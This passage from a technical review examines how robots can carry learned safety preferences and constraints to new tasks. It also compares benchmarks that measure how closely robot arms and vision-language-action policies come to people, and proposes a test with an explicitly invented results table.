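N is the smallest number of trajectories that the group ranks between any two whose order users disagree about. If users disagree, they disagree about at least one pair that is adjacent in the group's ranking, so N is zero. The threshold is therefore 90% for 10 trajectories and 99% for 100. A share above the threshold guarantees a complete takeover, but a smaller share can be enough. For example, if two groups disagree only about one adjacent pair, a bare majority determines the whole ranking.

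A large majority also biased the reward model in practice. In one experiment, simulated users who wanted the robot to stand still supplied ten times as much data as those who wanted it to move fast. The reward model still scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it gave too much reward for standing still. A robot that has to move quickly in its next task would carry over that bias along with the safety standard.

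The obvious way to reuse such a model is to mix it with the new task's reward, weighting the model by ω and the task reward by 1 − ω. Lin and Brown found the results very sensitive to ω. With unequal amounts of data and ω at 0.1, the robot did its tasks well but broke the safety rules on many of them. With ω at 0.9, it was safe on every task but did well only on those that resembled the majority's goal.

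### Reusing safe behaviour instead of scores

Lin and Brown instead carry over behaviour. A neural network takes 16 comparisons from a single user and encodes that user's goal as four numbers. These numbers are an input to a policy, so changing them switches the policy from one kind of preferred behaviour, or skill, to another. Lin and Brown trained the skills either with a learned reward or directly from the preference labels, using the method of Hejna and colleagues for the latter.

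They then froze the skills and trained a second policy, using only the new task's reward, to pick a skill at each step. If none of the skills brings the robot close to people, the second policy won't choose a close pass just because a detour earns less reward. An extra training term keeps this policy to skills like those in the data, because an unusual combination of the four numbers could produce behaviour that no user preferred.

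If every skill is optimal for its own learned reward, Lin and Brown prove that any combination of them is safe. For imperfect skills, they show that

$$\text{expected violations} \le \frac{m\,\delta}{K}$$

where m is the number of skills used in an attempt and δ is the most by which any of them falls short of its best possible score. With five skills, a shortfall of 2 points and a K of 10, the bound is one violation per attempt. But the robot may switch skills at every step, so m can be large and the bound weak. The proof also assumes that a safe continuation exists after each switch. An arm that is already swinging fast towards a shopper may not have one.

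The tests used six simulated environments. In three, a ball had to reach a target, run or circle without entering forbidden areas, and in the other three a simulated animal had to move in a given direction without exceeding a speed limit. Programs supplied all the labels, for two or four goals per environment. The new tasks used targets, speeds or directions different from the labelled ones, except in one environment, where the robot can move only forwards or backwards and both directions had labels. The table shows averages over the six environments.

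| Method | Task reward, relative to the reference | Violations, relative to task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills trained with a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills trained directly from labels | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Reference, which knows the true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The skills cut violations to 2–3% of the level for a robot that pursued only its task, and kept about 92% of the reference method's task reward. This is good evidence that a shared safety standard can carry over to a new goal without anyone writing it down.

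Most of the remaining violations came from Reach, where the two versions had 17% and 7% of the task-only level, compared with less than 2% in the other five environments. Reach is also the environment most like avoiding a shopper, because its six hazards appear in new places in every attempt, while the others have fixed boundaries or a speed limit.

The results also depend on how the labels are collected. In the main tests, simulated users with different goals all judged the same pairs of clips. When each group judged its own pairs, as a real crowd probably would, violations for the directly trained skills rose from 2% to 10% of the task-only level. Random errors in the labels also increased violations but hardly affected task reward, so a check on task performance would not have revealed the problem.

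The simulated robots had no arms and no people around them, and their bodies and the kind of hazard stayed the same throughout. Giving a rolling ball a new target is a much smaller change than switching from bagging a knife to handing it over.

### Inferring the constraint itself

A penalty is easier to reuse if the robot has learned it separately from the task. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, assume the task reward is known and use preferences to infer the penalties missing from it. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes which features of a situation carry a penalty and how large each penalty is, and favours the proposals that best explain the preferences.

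People sort the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, instead of comparing every pair. The algorithm treats each demonstration as better than every one in a lower group, so three groups of 60 demonstrations give 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 comparisons.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has trouble separating bad from very bad, because an ordering does not say how much worse something is. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore add a margin m to the formula:

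$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\bar r(A) - m}}{e^{\bar r(A) - m} + e^{\bar r(B)}}$$

where r̄ is the average reward per step. If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts an 88% preference for A without a margin but only 50% with a margin of 2. To get back to 88%, the learned gap has to grow to 4. The person only has to say roughly how the gaps between groups compare, for example that the second is four times the first, and the researchers tune the margins to match.

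In one simulation, a point had to move past two forbidden areas with true penalties of 10 and 100. Standard preference learning assigned penalties to features that had none. The new method identified the two penalized features, and the margins brought its estimate of the larger penalty closer to the true value. The researchers also applied the method to a simulated Fetch arm that had to reach past two forbidden boxes.

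These penalties remain soft. A penalty of 100 would outweigh the 8 points of reward lost to a detour, but not a gain of more than 100 from passing close to someone. Papadimitriou and Brown did not test the penalties on a new task. Their forbidden areas were also fixed in space, so a penalty for entering one would no longer protect a shopper who moved to another part of the shop.

### Why varied tasks prevent over-cautious constraints

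*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that learns constraints from expert demonstrations instead of preferences. If the expert does not take an available faster way of doing a task, that way is probably forbidden. The method alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraint and changing the constraint to penalise anything that policy does that the expert does not.

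A constraint learned from demonstrations of a single task tends to forbid everything the expert had no reason to do. Suppose a counter has ten zones, a shopper stands in one of them, and the expert's path crosses three others. A constraint that forbids all seven remaining zones fits the demonstrations, even though six are harmless. If other tasks take the expert through those six, only the shopper's zone can stay forbidden.

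Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for every step inside one. A constraint learned from one task included walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze, and the resulting policies matched the expert on both reward and constraint violations.

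The method also deals with the detour problem, because it keeps the constraint's shape but sets its weight separately for each task. If the detour lowers the task reward by 8, the weight can rise above 8.

All ten maze tasks had demonstrations, so only theory supports transfer to entirely new tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that if new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, then with enough training tasks the average number of violations will be close to the expert's or lower. Halving the allowed error takes about four times as many tasks. Guaranteeing safety on any task would take as many different experts as there are combinations of situation and action, or 400 even for a toy counter with 100 positions and four possible moves.

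The robot also has to know the reward for each task, and the constraint has to be the same in all of them. A constraint on hitting a maze wall can stay the same because the wall doesn't move. For a person who moves, the constraint would have to be about distance from the person. Like a preference, this constraint requires the right description of the scene.

### Writing the limits down

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses written rules instead of inferred ones. A program checks for five kinds of danger: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation counts as 1, and the researchers train a VLA with an adjustable penalty to keep the total below a limit.

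The SafeVLA team deliberately provoked violations, using 150,000 simulated homes and 800,000 digital objects. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Compared with FLaRe, an earlier training method, SafeVLA reduced the total violation score by 83.58% and slightly raised success on all three tasks. On the hardest task, finding and picking up an object, the score fell from 43.4 to 8.1 per attempt. The trained robot therefore still committed violations, although the training formula sets a firm limit on them. None of the five rules mentions people.

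Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that an average limit can hide occasional serious violations, and that a penalty applied everywhere makes robots timid even where there is no danger. They estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is now. Leaving out a discount for later steps, the estimate is

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_t \ell(s_t)$$

where ℓ is the safety margin at each step and falls below zero when the robot breaks a rule. Suppose one path has margins of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1 metres and another has 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The first has the higher average, but V uses each path's lowest margin and so favours the second.

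When the safety estimate is well above zero, training improves only the task reward. Otherwise it improves only safety, so a large task reward cannot offset a violation. To test whether this switch mattered, Tayal and Nambi replaced it with an ordinary penalty based on the same safety estimates. On a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the share of attempts that reached the goal without a violation fell from 54% to 33%.

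The safety margins come from a vision-language model that answers fixed questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The only other label is whether anything unsafe happened during the attempt, so the vision-language model's mistakes become part of what the robot treats as safe.

The paper reports 57% lower violation costs than SafeVLA across five simulated environments, although the reductions in its main table average 47%. Violation-free success rose by 13 percentage points. In one test, where a Franka arm had to reach past an upright cylinder, the violation cost fell from 13.4 to 3.5 and success rose from 34% to 45%, so more than half of the attempts still failed or broke a rule.

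Tayal and Nambi also changed the colours and lighting in three of the environments, without retraining either policy. The table shows the violation cost per attempt before and after the change.

| Simulated task | SafeVLA, before | SafeVLA, after | ShieldVLA, before | ShieldVLA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 14.6 | 22.7 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Finding an object at home | 1.82 | 3.27 | 1.44 | 0.77 |
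| Fetching an object at home | 8.98 | 12.66 | 5.50 | 7.18 |

ShieldVLA was safer in every case, but not always less sensitive to the change. On the TurtleBot task, both methods' costs rose by about 55%, while violation-free success fell by only 3 or 4 percentage points. The success rate would again not have shown most of the loss of safety.

Tayal and Nambi suggest that ShieldVLA's safety estimates become more cautious when the image looks unfamiliar, which triggers the switch to safety sooner. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their design, because the switch operates only during training. They did not repeat the colour and lighting tests on the Franka arm, and they did not change the obstacles' shape or the task.

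Both methods also need the robot to come close to violations during training, which is acceptable in simulation but not beside a real shopper. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to avoid this by training on a video model's predictions of how unsafe the robot's actions would be.

### Correcting the arm as it moves

A safety layer can also leave the policy unchanged and correct its actions just before the arm carries them out. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a layer, AEGIS, in *VLSA*. A vision-language model first identifies the object most likely to be in the way. Other software finds it in the image and uses depth cameras to work out its position and shape. AEGIS then draws one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper, and keeps the two from touching.

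If u_VLA is the action that the policy proposes and h is the distance between the ellipsoids, the layer solves

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -10\,h$$

It therefore makes the smallest correction that keeps the gap from closing too fast. The gap may shrink by at most 50 centimetres per second when it is 5 centimetres wide, by at most 10 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre wide, and not at all when it is zero. The calculation doesn't use the task reward, so the limit stays just as strict when a new task requires a longer detour.

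Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated attempts with household objects in the way. The policy π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of attempts by itself and in 68.9% with AEGIS. Its success rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because knocked-over obstacles no longer blocked the target. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The researchers noticed that a correction can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the policy may then be unable to resume the task.

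AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet nearly a third of attempts ended in a collision. The proof assumes that the software has chosen the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions. For example, the software removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which on a person could include an outstretched hand.

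Like GRAPE's safety cost, the layer does not account for the elbow or any long blade that sticks out beyond the gripper's fixed ellipsoid. The researchers leave fast-moving obstacles for future work. They also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm but published those results only as a video, without success or collision rates.

### Which limit applies, and to whom?

People can inspect a written limit, and no task reward can outweigh it while the robot is running. The argument for learning is that people can't list everything they care about in advance, and hand-written preferences barely helped near people at the Cornell checkout. A layer like AEGIS prevents contact, but it doesn't encode whether a shopper wants 20 centimetres or a metre between them and a knife.

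Choosing the right rule for a new situation is also a transfer problem. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) tests this with 93 safety rules and 150 held-out combinations of task and scene. Its learned model selected relevant rules better than a search based on similarity of meaning, but it still missed many that applied, and the robot would not enforce those.

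Preference comparisons can be used to learn a safety limit. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a judge compares two images only for how safe they are under a constraint stated in words, such as avoiding a wine bottle. The judge considers both the gripper and whatever the robot is holding. Because the judge ignores progress on the task, a filter can enforce what it learns from these comparisons whatever the task reward is.

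A learned penalty and a fixed limit both use the person's position, so neither has any effect if the robot hasn't detected anyone. If its cameras miss the shopper on one pass in 50, even a perfect limit leaves 20 passes in every 1,000 unprotected. Engineers can allow for errors in a person's position by increasing the required distance, but that doesn't help with someone the robot hasn't detected.

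Some new tasks also require a different limit. An arm that always stays 60 centimetres from people cannot hand anyone a knife, so the old preference should not carry over unchanged to that task. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) sets a separate limit for each task on a real Franka arm. The arm may not touch a person who is sorting blocks beside it. When it takes a block from someone's hand or brings a fork to their mouth, contact is part of the task, so the limit is on impact energy instead. The measured feeding tests used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and the researchers tried the arm with a real person only in informal tests.

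## How do benchmarks test robots working around people?

Most manipulation benchmarks have no people in the scene, so they can't measure how close a robot comes to anyone. In 2026, several research groups added simulated people, but the policies they tested learned from demonstrations. We can therefore learn a lot from their results about how current policies behave near people, but very little about learned preferences. A related benchmark included a preference-trained policy, but its scenes contain no people.

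### HARP-Bench

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) contains 37 simulated tasks in which an animated person shares a table with a robot arm and affects the robot's job in one of four ways.

| Human activity | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 7 | After chopping vegetables, the person offers the knife, and the robot has to put it in a knife box |
| Contribution | 10 | The person puts one shoe in a box, and the robot has to add the other |
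| Interruption | 10 | The person picks up a bowl the robot needs, and the robot has to wait for it |
| Co-presence | 10 | The person does unrelated work while the robot stacks bowls |

The last three groups use the same ten tasks, such as stacking bowls or filling a bread basket, so researchers can compare different kinds of human activity on the same task.

The people are avatars with 46 different appearances, and their movements come mostly from recordings of real people. An interruption can start when the gripper nears the object the robot needs. Otherwise the avatars follow a script, so they don't step back from a fast-moving arm as a real shopper might.

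A program calculates the distance between the robot and the avatar's body at every time step. Zhou and colleagues derive three measures from it:

- The collision rate is the share of attempts in which the robot touches the person. Any contact makes the attempt a failure, even if the robot finishes the task.
- The minimum distance is the closest the robot comes to the person in an attempt, averaged over all attempts.
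- The violation rate is the share of time steps in which the robot is less than 10 centimetres from the person.

Suppose an attempt lasts 200 steps, and the arm spends 10 of them within 10 centimetres of the person and comes as close as 6 centimetres. The attempt has no collision, a minimum distance of 6 centimetres and a violation rate of 5%. The program measures distance from the robot's own parts, so the blade of a knife in the gripper doesn't count.

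Zhou and colleagues trained the policies on 300 demonstrations per task, then tested each policy 100 times on every task. The tests used new starting conditions but the same tasks and kinds of object as training. The researchers compared the learned policies with two hand-programmed experts that use a motion planner and are given the position of every object. One is also given information about what the person is doing.

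| Policy | Success | Touched the person | Minimum distance | Time within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert that knows what the person is doing | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
| Expert that does not | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

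π0 and SmolVLA are VLAs, while ACT and Diffusion Policy are smaller imitation-learning methods. π0 succeeded about twice as often as ACT but also touched the person about twice as often. ACT did best of the four on every safety measure, although this does not prove that it had learned to avoid people. A policy that rarely reaches for the right object also has fewer chances to bump into someone reaching for it.

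The second expert's results suggest that it collided with people mostly when they were taking part in the task, rather than working nearby. It succeeded in 97% of co-presence attempts, so it touched the person in at most 3% of them. Its overall collision rate was 29.9%, so it must have touched the person in about 40% of attempts in the other three groups. A benchmark that included only bystanders would have made this expert look much safer than it was.

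None of the learned policies succeeded at taking the knife from the person or delivering an object to the person's hand. Zhou and colleagues attribute 60–66% of the learned policies' failures to poor manipulation or not recovering after the person changed something, and 22–27% to collisions. The collision range does not fit ACT, because collisions could account for only about 11% of its failures.

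### Does training with people present help?

To measure the effect of training with people, Zhou and colleagues trained ACT separately on each of 25 tasks, either alone or with an avatar present, using the same number of demonstrations in both cases.

| Test condition | Trained without people | Trained with people |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 42% | 41% |
| Contribution | 10% | 18% |
| Interruption | 5% | 8% |
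| Co-presence | 14% | 19% |

Average success around people rose from 10% to 15%. The comparison measures only success, so it is unclear whether the robot touched people less often or became better at the tasks. After this training, a person doing unrelated work still cut success by more than half.

The researchers then ran ACT on a real xArm that had to put objects in a bin, with 30 trials per condition. A policy trained in simulation without people succeeded in 40% of trials when it worked alone. When a person helped fill the bin, it succeeded in 4 trials (13%), while a policy trained with simulated helpers succeeded in 10 (33%). The 95% intervals for these two rates overlap (5–30% and 19–51%). When a person interrupted by picking up or inspecting an object, both policies failed every time.

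The real trials did not measure how far the arm stayed from the person, because the equipment wasn't precise enough. They show that some task skill transfers from simulation to reality, but provide no evidence about that distance.

### Why a safe distance depends on speed

The 10-centimetre threshold in HARP-Bench is the researchers' own choice, based loosely on a principle called speed and separation monitoring. The principle appears in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that work alongside people. The industry guide *Cobot Safety* explains that, under this principle, a robot adjusts its speed to its distance from a person and stops if that distance falls below a minimum.

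The minimum depends on speed because both the person and the robot keep moving while the robot reacts and brakes. If the robot brakes steadily, a simplified calculation is

$$d = v_p\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_r\,t_b + m$$

where v_p and v_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, t_r is the robot's reaction time, t_b is its braking time and m is a margin for measurement errors.

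Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to brake. In that time the person covers 48 centimetres and the arm covers 10, so the minimum distance between them, before adding the margin, is 58 centimetres. If the arm moves at only 0.1 metres per second and brakes in 0.04 seconds, the minimum falls to about 24 centimetres. If the person is also standing still, it is about 1 centimetre.

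A fixed limit of 10 centimetres is therefore much too short in some situations and longer than necessary in others. It can still help compare policies in the same scenes. But some tasks, such as placing an object in someone's hand, require the robot to come closer, and even the expert that never touched anyone spent 5.7% of its time closer than 10 centimetres.

ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. Clause 5.14.5 now covers speed and separation monitoring, and a mandatory annex covers the separation distance. ISO still lists the 2016 specification as current but marks it for revision.

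The new edition would not cover an arm that works beside shoppers. It excludes household products, service robots that the public can approach and any setting open to the public. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can validate only a whole application as collaborative, including the items the robot handles and its task program. The application that engineers must validate therefore changes if the robot handles scissors instead of knives, or hands items over instead of bagging them.

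### Are the people in the test new to the robot?

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 simulated tasks in five groups, each with three levels of difficulty. Four groups test physical safety, and the fifth tests whether models refuse unsafe instructions. For the physical groups, policies learn from 19,664 collision-free demonstrations of levels 0 and 1, while level 2 is held out.

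In the human–robot interaction group, level 0 uses the normal scene, level 1 moves the person and the objects, and level 2, which differs between groups, rewords the instruction. The hardest level therefore tests new wording rather than new people. π0.5 did best, succeeding in 85%, 89% and 83% of attempts at levels 0, 1 and 2.

Another group comes closer to testing policies around new people. The arm has to work around a simulated human hand that is holding something. The hand is still at level 0 and moves at level 1. At level 2, it takes a pose that was not in the demonstrations and holds an unfamiliar object. π0.5 succeeded in 55%, 59% and 51% of attempts at levels 0, 1 and 2. The drop from level 0 to level 2 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the new pose and object did not clearly lower the success rate.

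An attempt succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal without breaking a safety rule, such as touching a protected object or pressing too hard on a hand. Cui and colleagues also report collisions separately. With the unfamiliar hands, π0.5 collided in 10% of attempts, so most of its failures there were not collisions. Policies also failed by hesitating until time ran out or by picking up the wrong object. With the same hands, a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene never collided and succeeded in 87% of attempts.

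OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate fell from 20% to 11.7% when it was trained on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50. π0.5's rate fell less, from 12.7% to 10%, or from about 19 to 15 collisions in 150 attempts, which could be chance. The content of the demonstrations also matters. In a separate comparison, both policies collided in at least 60% of attempts after training on demonstrations without obstacles.

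*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies on human movements that they did not see in training. In its 13 simulated tasks, the person is an instructor who shows the robot what to do, a collaborator who works with it or an intruder who interferes. A generative model produced 2,000 movements, of which 786 passed the researchers' checks. For each task, the researchers trained policies on 50 of these movements and tested them on 10 others, which differed in timing, motion and starting scene.

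GR00T N1.5, a VLA, succeeded in 53% of attempts when the person acted as an instructor, 50% when they acted as a collaborator and 10% when they acted as an intruder. Neither of the other two policies did better in any role. GR00T's safety scores were 0.99, 1.00 and 0.74 out of 1, respectively. These scores can combine avoiding collisions, avoiding contact with people, recognising contradictory instructions and recovering from disruption. The lower score with intruders could therefore mean that the arm touched people more often or that it recovered badly, and these have very different consequences for the person.

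Liu and colleagues also trained GR00T for a small real arm, using 20 real demonstrations for each of three tasks. Adding simulated interactions to the training raised the number of successes from 3 to 13 in 30 trials, and from 0 to 4 in 10 in the task with an intruder. Zhou and colleagues had no success with interruptions on their real arm, but they trained it only on simulated data. Neither group measured clearance in its real trials.

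### Unsafe success, and one policy trained on preferences

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often robots complete a task unsafely. It adds safety checks to two existing benchmarks, LIBERO and the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa-365, without changing the tasks. The checks flag problems such as a contact force above 200 newtons, a held object tilted by more than 15 degrees or another object pushed by more than 5 millimetres. A check does not apply if the task requires violating it, such as tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

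On LIBERO, 15 policies had success rates above 90%, but they broke at least one rule in 18–28% of attempts. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful attempts were unsafe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, at 82%, but came sixth of nine on safety.

*SafeStage* (2026), which scores safety separately before, during and after a task, also reports that policies often complete tasks while breaking safety rules.

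Some of the violations may come from the tasks themselves. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule. Either the task is very hard to do safely or the rule is too strict for it.

Fan and colleagues also score how serious a violation is. For each attempt, they take the worst value of

$$\text{severity} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{amount over the limit}}{\text{severe level} - \text{limit}}\right)$$

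The limit for contact force is 200 newtons, and the severe level is 400. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 300 scores 0.5, so a touch barely over the limit doesn't count the same as a hard blow.

They also used the safety checks to train π0.5 on preferences. They collected 1,600 of the policy's own attempts at one group of LIBERO tasks and formed 607 pairs from them. Both attempts in a pair began from the same position and completed the task, but only one was safe. The labels therefore depended only on how the robot did the task, whereas GRAPE's also depended on whether it succeeded.

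After direct preference optimisation on these pairs, the share of safe attempts rose from 85% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. Success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. This is good evidence that preference tuning can make a competent policy safer, but weak evidence of transfer. A program supplied the labels, and the test used the same tasks with new starting positions. The scenes contained no people, and Fan and colleagues leave checks on human proximity to future work.

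### Can a vision-language model see a collision coming?

Some safety methods, including ShieldVLA and AEGIS, use a vision-language model to judge what is near the robot. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests how well such models recognise collisions. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, has 2,940 simulated episodes in which a four-legged robot with an arm shares a home with a moving humanoid.

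The models saw three moments from an episode. One task was to decide whether the robot was safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. The other was to warn of a collision before it happened. The clips that required a warning about the person ended 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact. Other clips showed a near miss, in which the robot came close to the person but touched nothing. The correct answers came from the simulator's contact records. The models received no training for the benchmark, so it has no held-out split.

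The main measure is macro-F1, which weights the three possible answers equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best of three models scored 56% at recognising the current state and 51% at giving warnings. With views from several cameras, a human expert scored 74% and 75%. The expert raised false alarms on 22% of near misses, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on at least 70%. The models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

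Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics, raised fewer false alarms but was not better overall. An overhead map of the robot's and the person's paths also reduced false alarms for all three models, but it made them worse at recognising contact that was already happening.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with recordings of a real robot moving among people. GPT-5.5 correctly identified whether the robot was within a metre of someone 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its distance estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24). A robot could therefore have learned the right clearance and still pass too close because its monitor estimates the distance incorrectly.

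The benchmarks differ in what they hold out and in how they represent people.

| Benchmark | Held out | How people appear | What it scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP-Bench | Starting conditions | Avatars with recorded movements | Success, collisions, distance | Best learned policy succeeds in 19% of attempts and touches the person in 21% |
| LIBERO-Safety | Wording, or hand poses and held objects | Simulated people and hands | Success without violations, collisions | π0.5 succeeds in 51% of attempts around unfamiliar hands |
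| HRIBench | Human movements and timing | Avatars with generated movements | Success, timing, safety | Success is 10% with intruders |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Starting positions, in the preference test | No people | Success, safety, severity | High success often hides violations |
| TouchSafeBench | No training for the benchmark | Moving humanoids | Recognition of contact, warnings | Best score is 56%, against 74% for a human expert |

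### A test with new objects and new people

None of these studies taught a robot a preference about people and then tested it with other people. Researchers could build such a test largely from existing parts.

Benchmarks could start with an arm that can already carry knives and sponges past a person. Judges would compare pairs of successful attempts from the same starting position, as in Fan and colleagues' pairs, and choose the one they would prefer if they were standing there. The sponges are important because, with labels for knives alone, researchers couldn't tell whether a preference applies only to sharp things or to everything the arm carries.

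The test would then use scissors and a folded cloth, with people whose appearance and movements were not in training. HARP-Bench already has 46 avatars, so researchers could train with 30 and keep 16 for the test. The clearance for each item would reveal which rule the robot had learned, as in these invented results:

| What the robot learned | Knife (taught) | Sponge (taught) | Scissors (new) | Cloth (new) |
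|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sharp things away from people | 60 cm | 20 cm | 60 cm | 20 cm |
| Keep knives away from people | 60 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Keep knives and anything unfamiliar away | 60 cm | 20 cm | 60 cm | 60 cm |

With only knives and scissors, the first and third rows would look the same.

Researchers should measure the distance from the person to the nearest part of the arm or the item it carries, such as the blade of a knife. They should report the closest passes separately, because an average can hide them. They should also report the success rate, because an arm can keep its distance by never moving.

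Whether people like how the arm moves depends on more than distance. A fast pass at 50 centimetres with the blade pointing at someone may feel worse than a slow one at 30 centimetres with the blade turned away. New participants should therefore rate how comfortable they felt and, separately, how well the robot did the task. They could begin with simulated passes, then stand beside a real arm carrying blunt replicas while motion-capture cameras record the distance.

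Using both measures would also help explain a poor result. If the arm comes closer to new people than to the people in training, its behaviour has not transferred. If it keeps the same distance but the new people rate it lower, the behaviour has transferred, but they may have different preferences.
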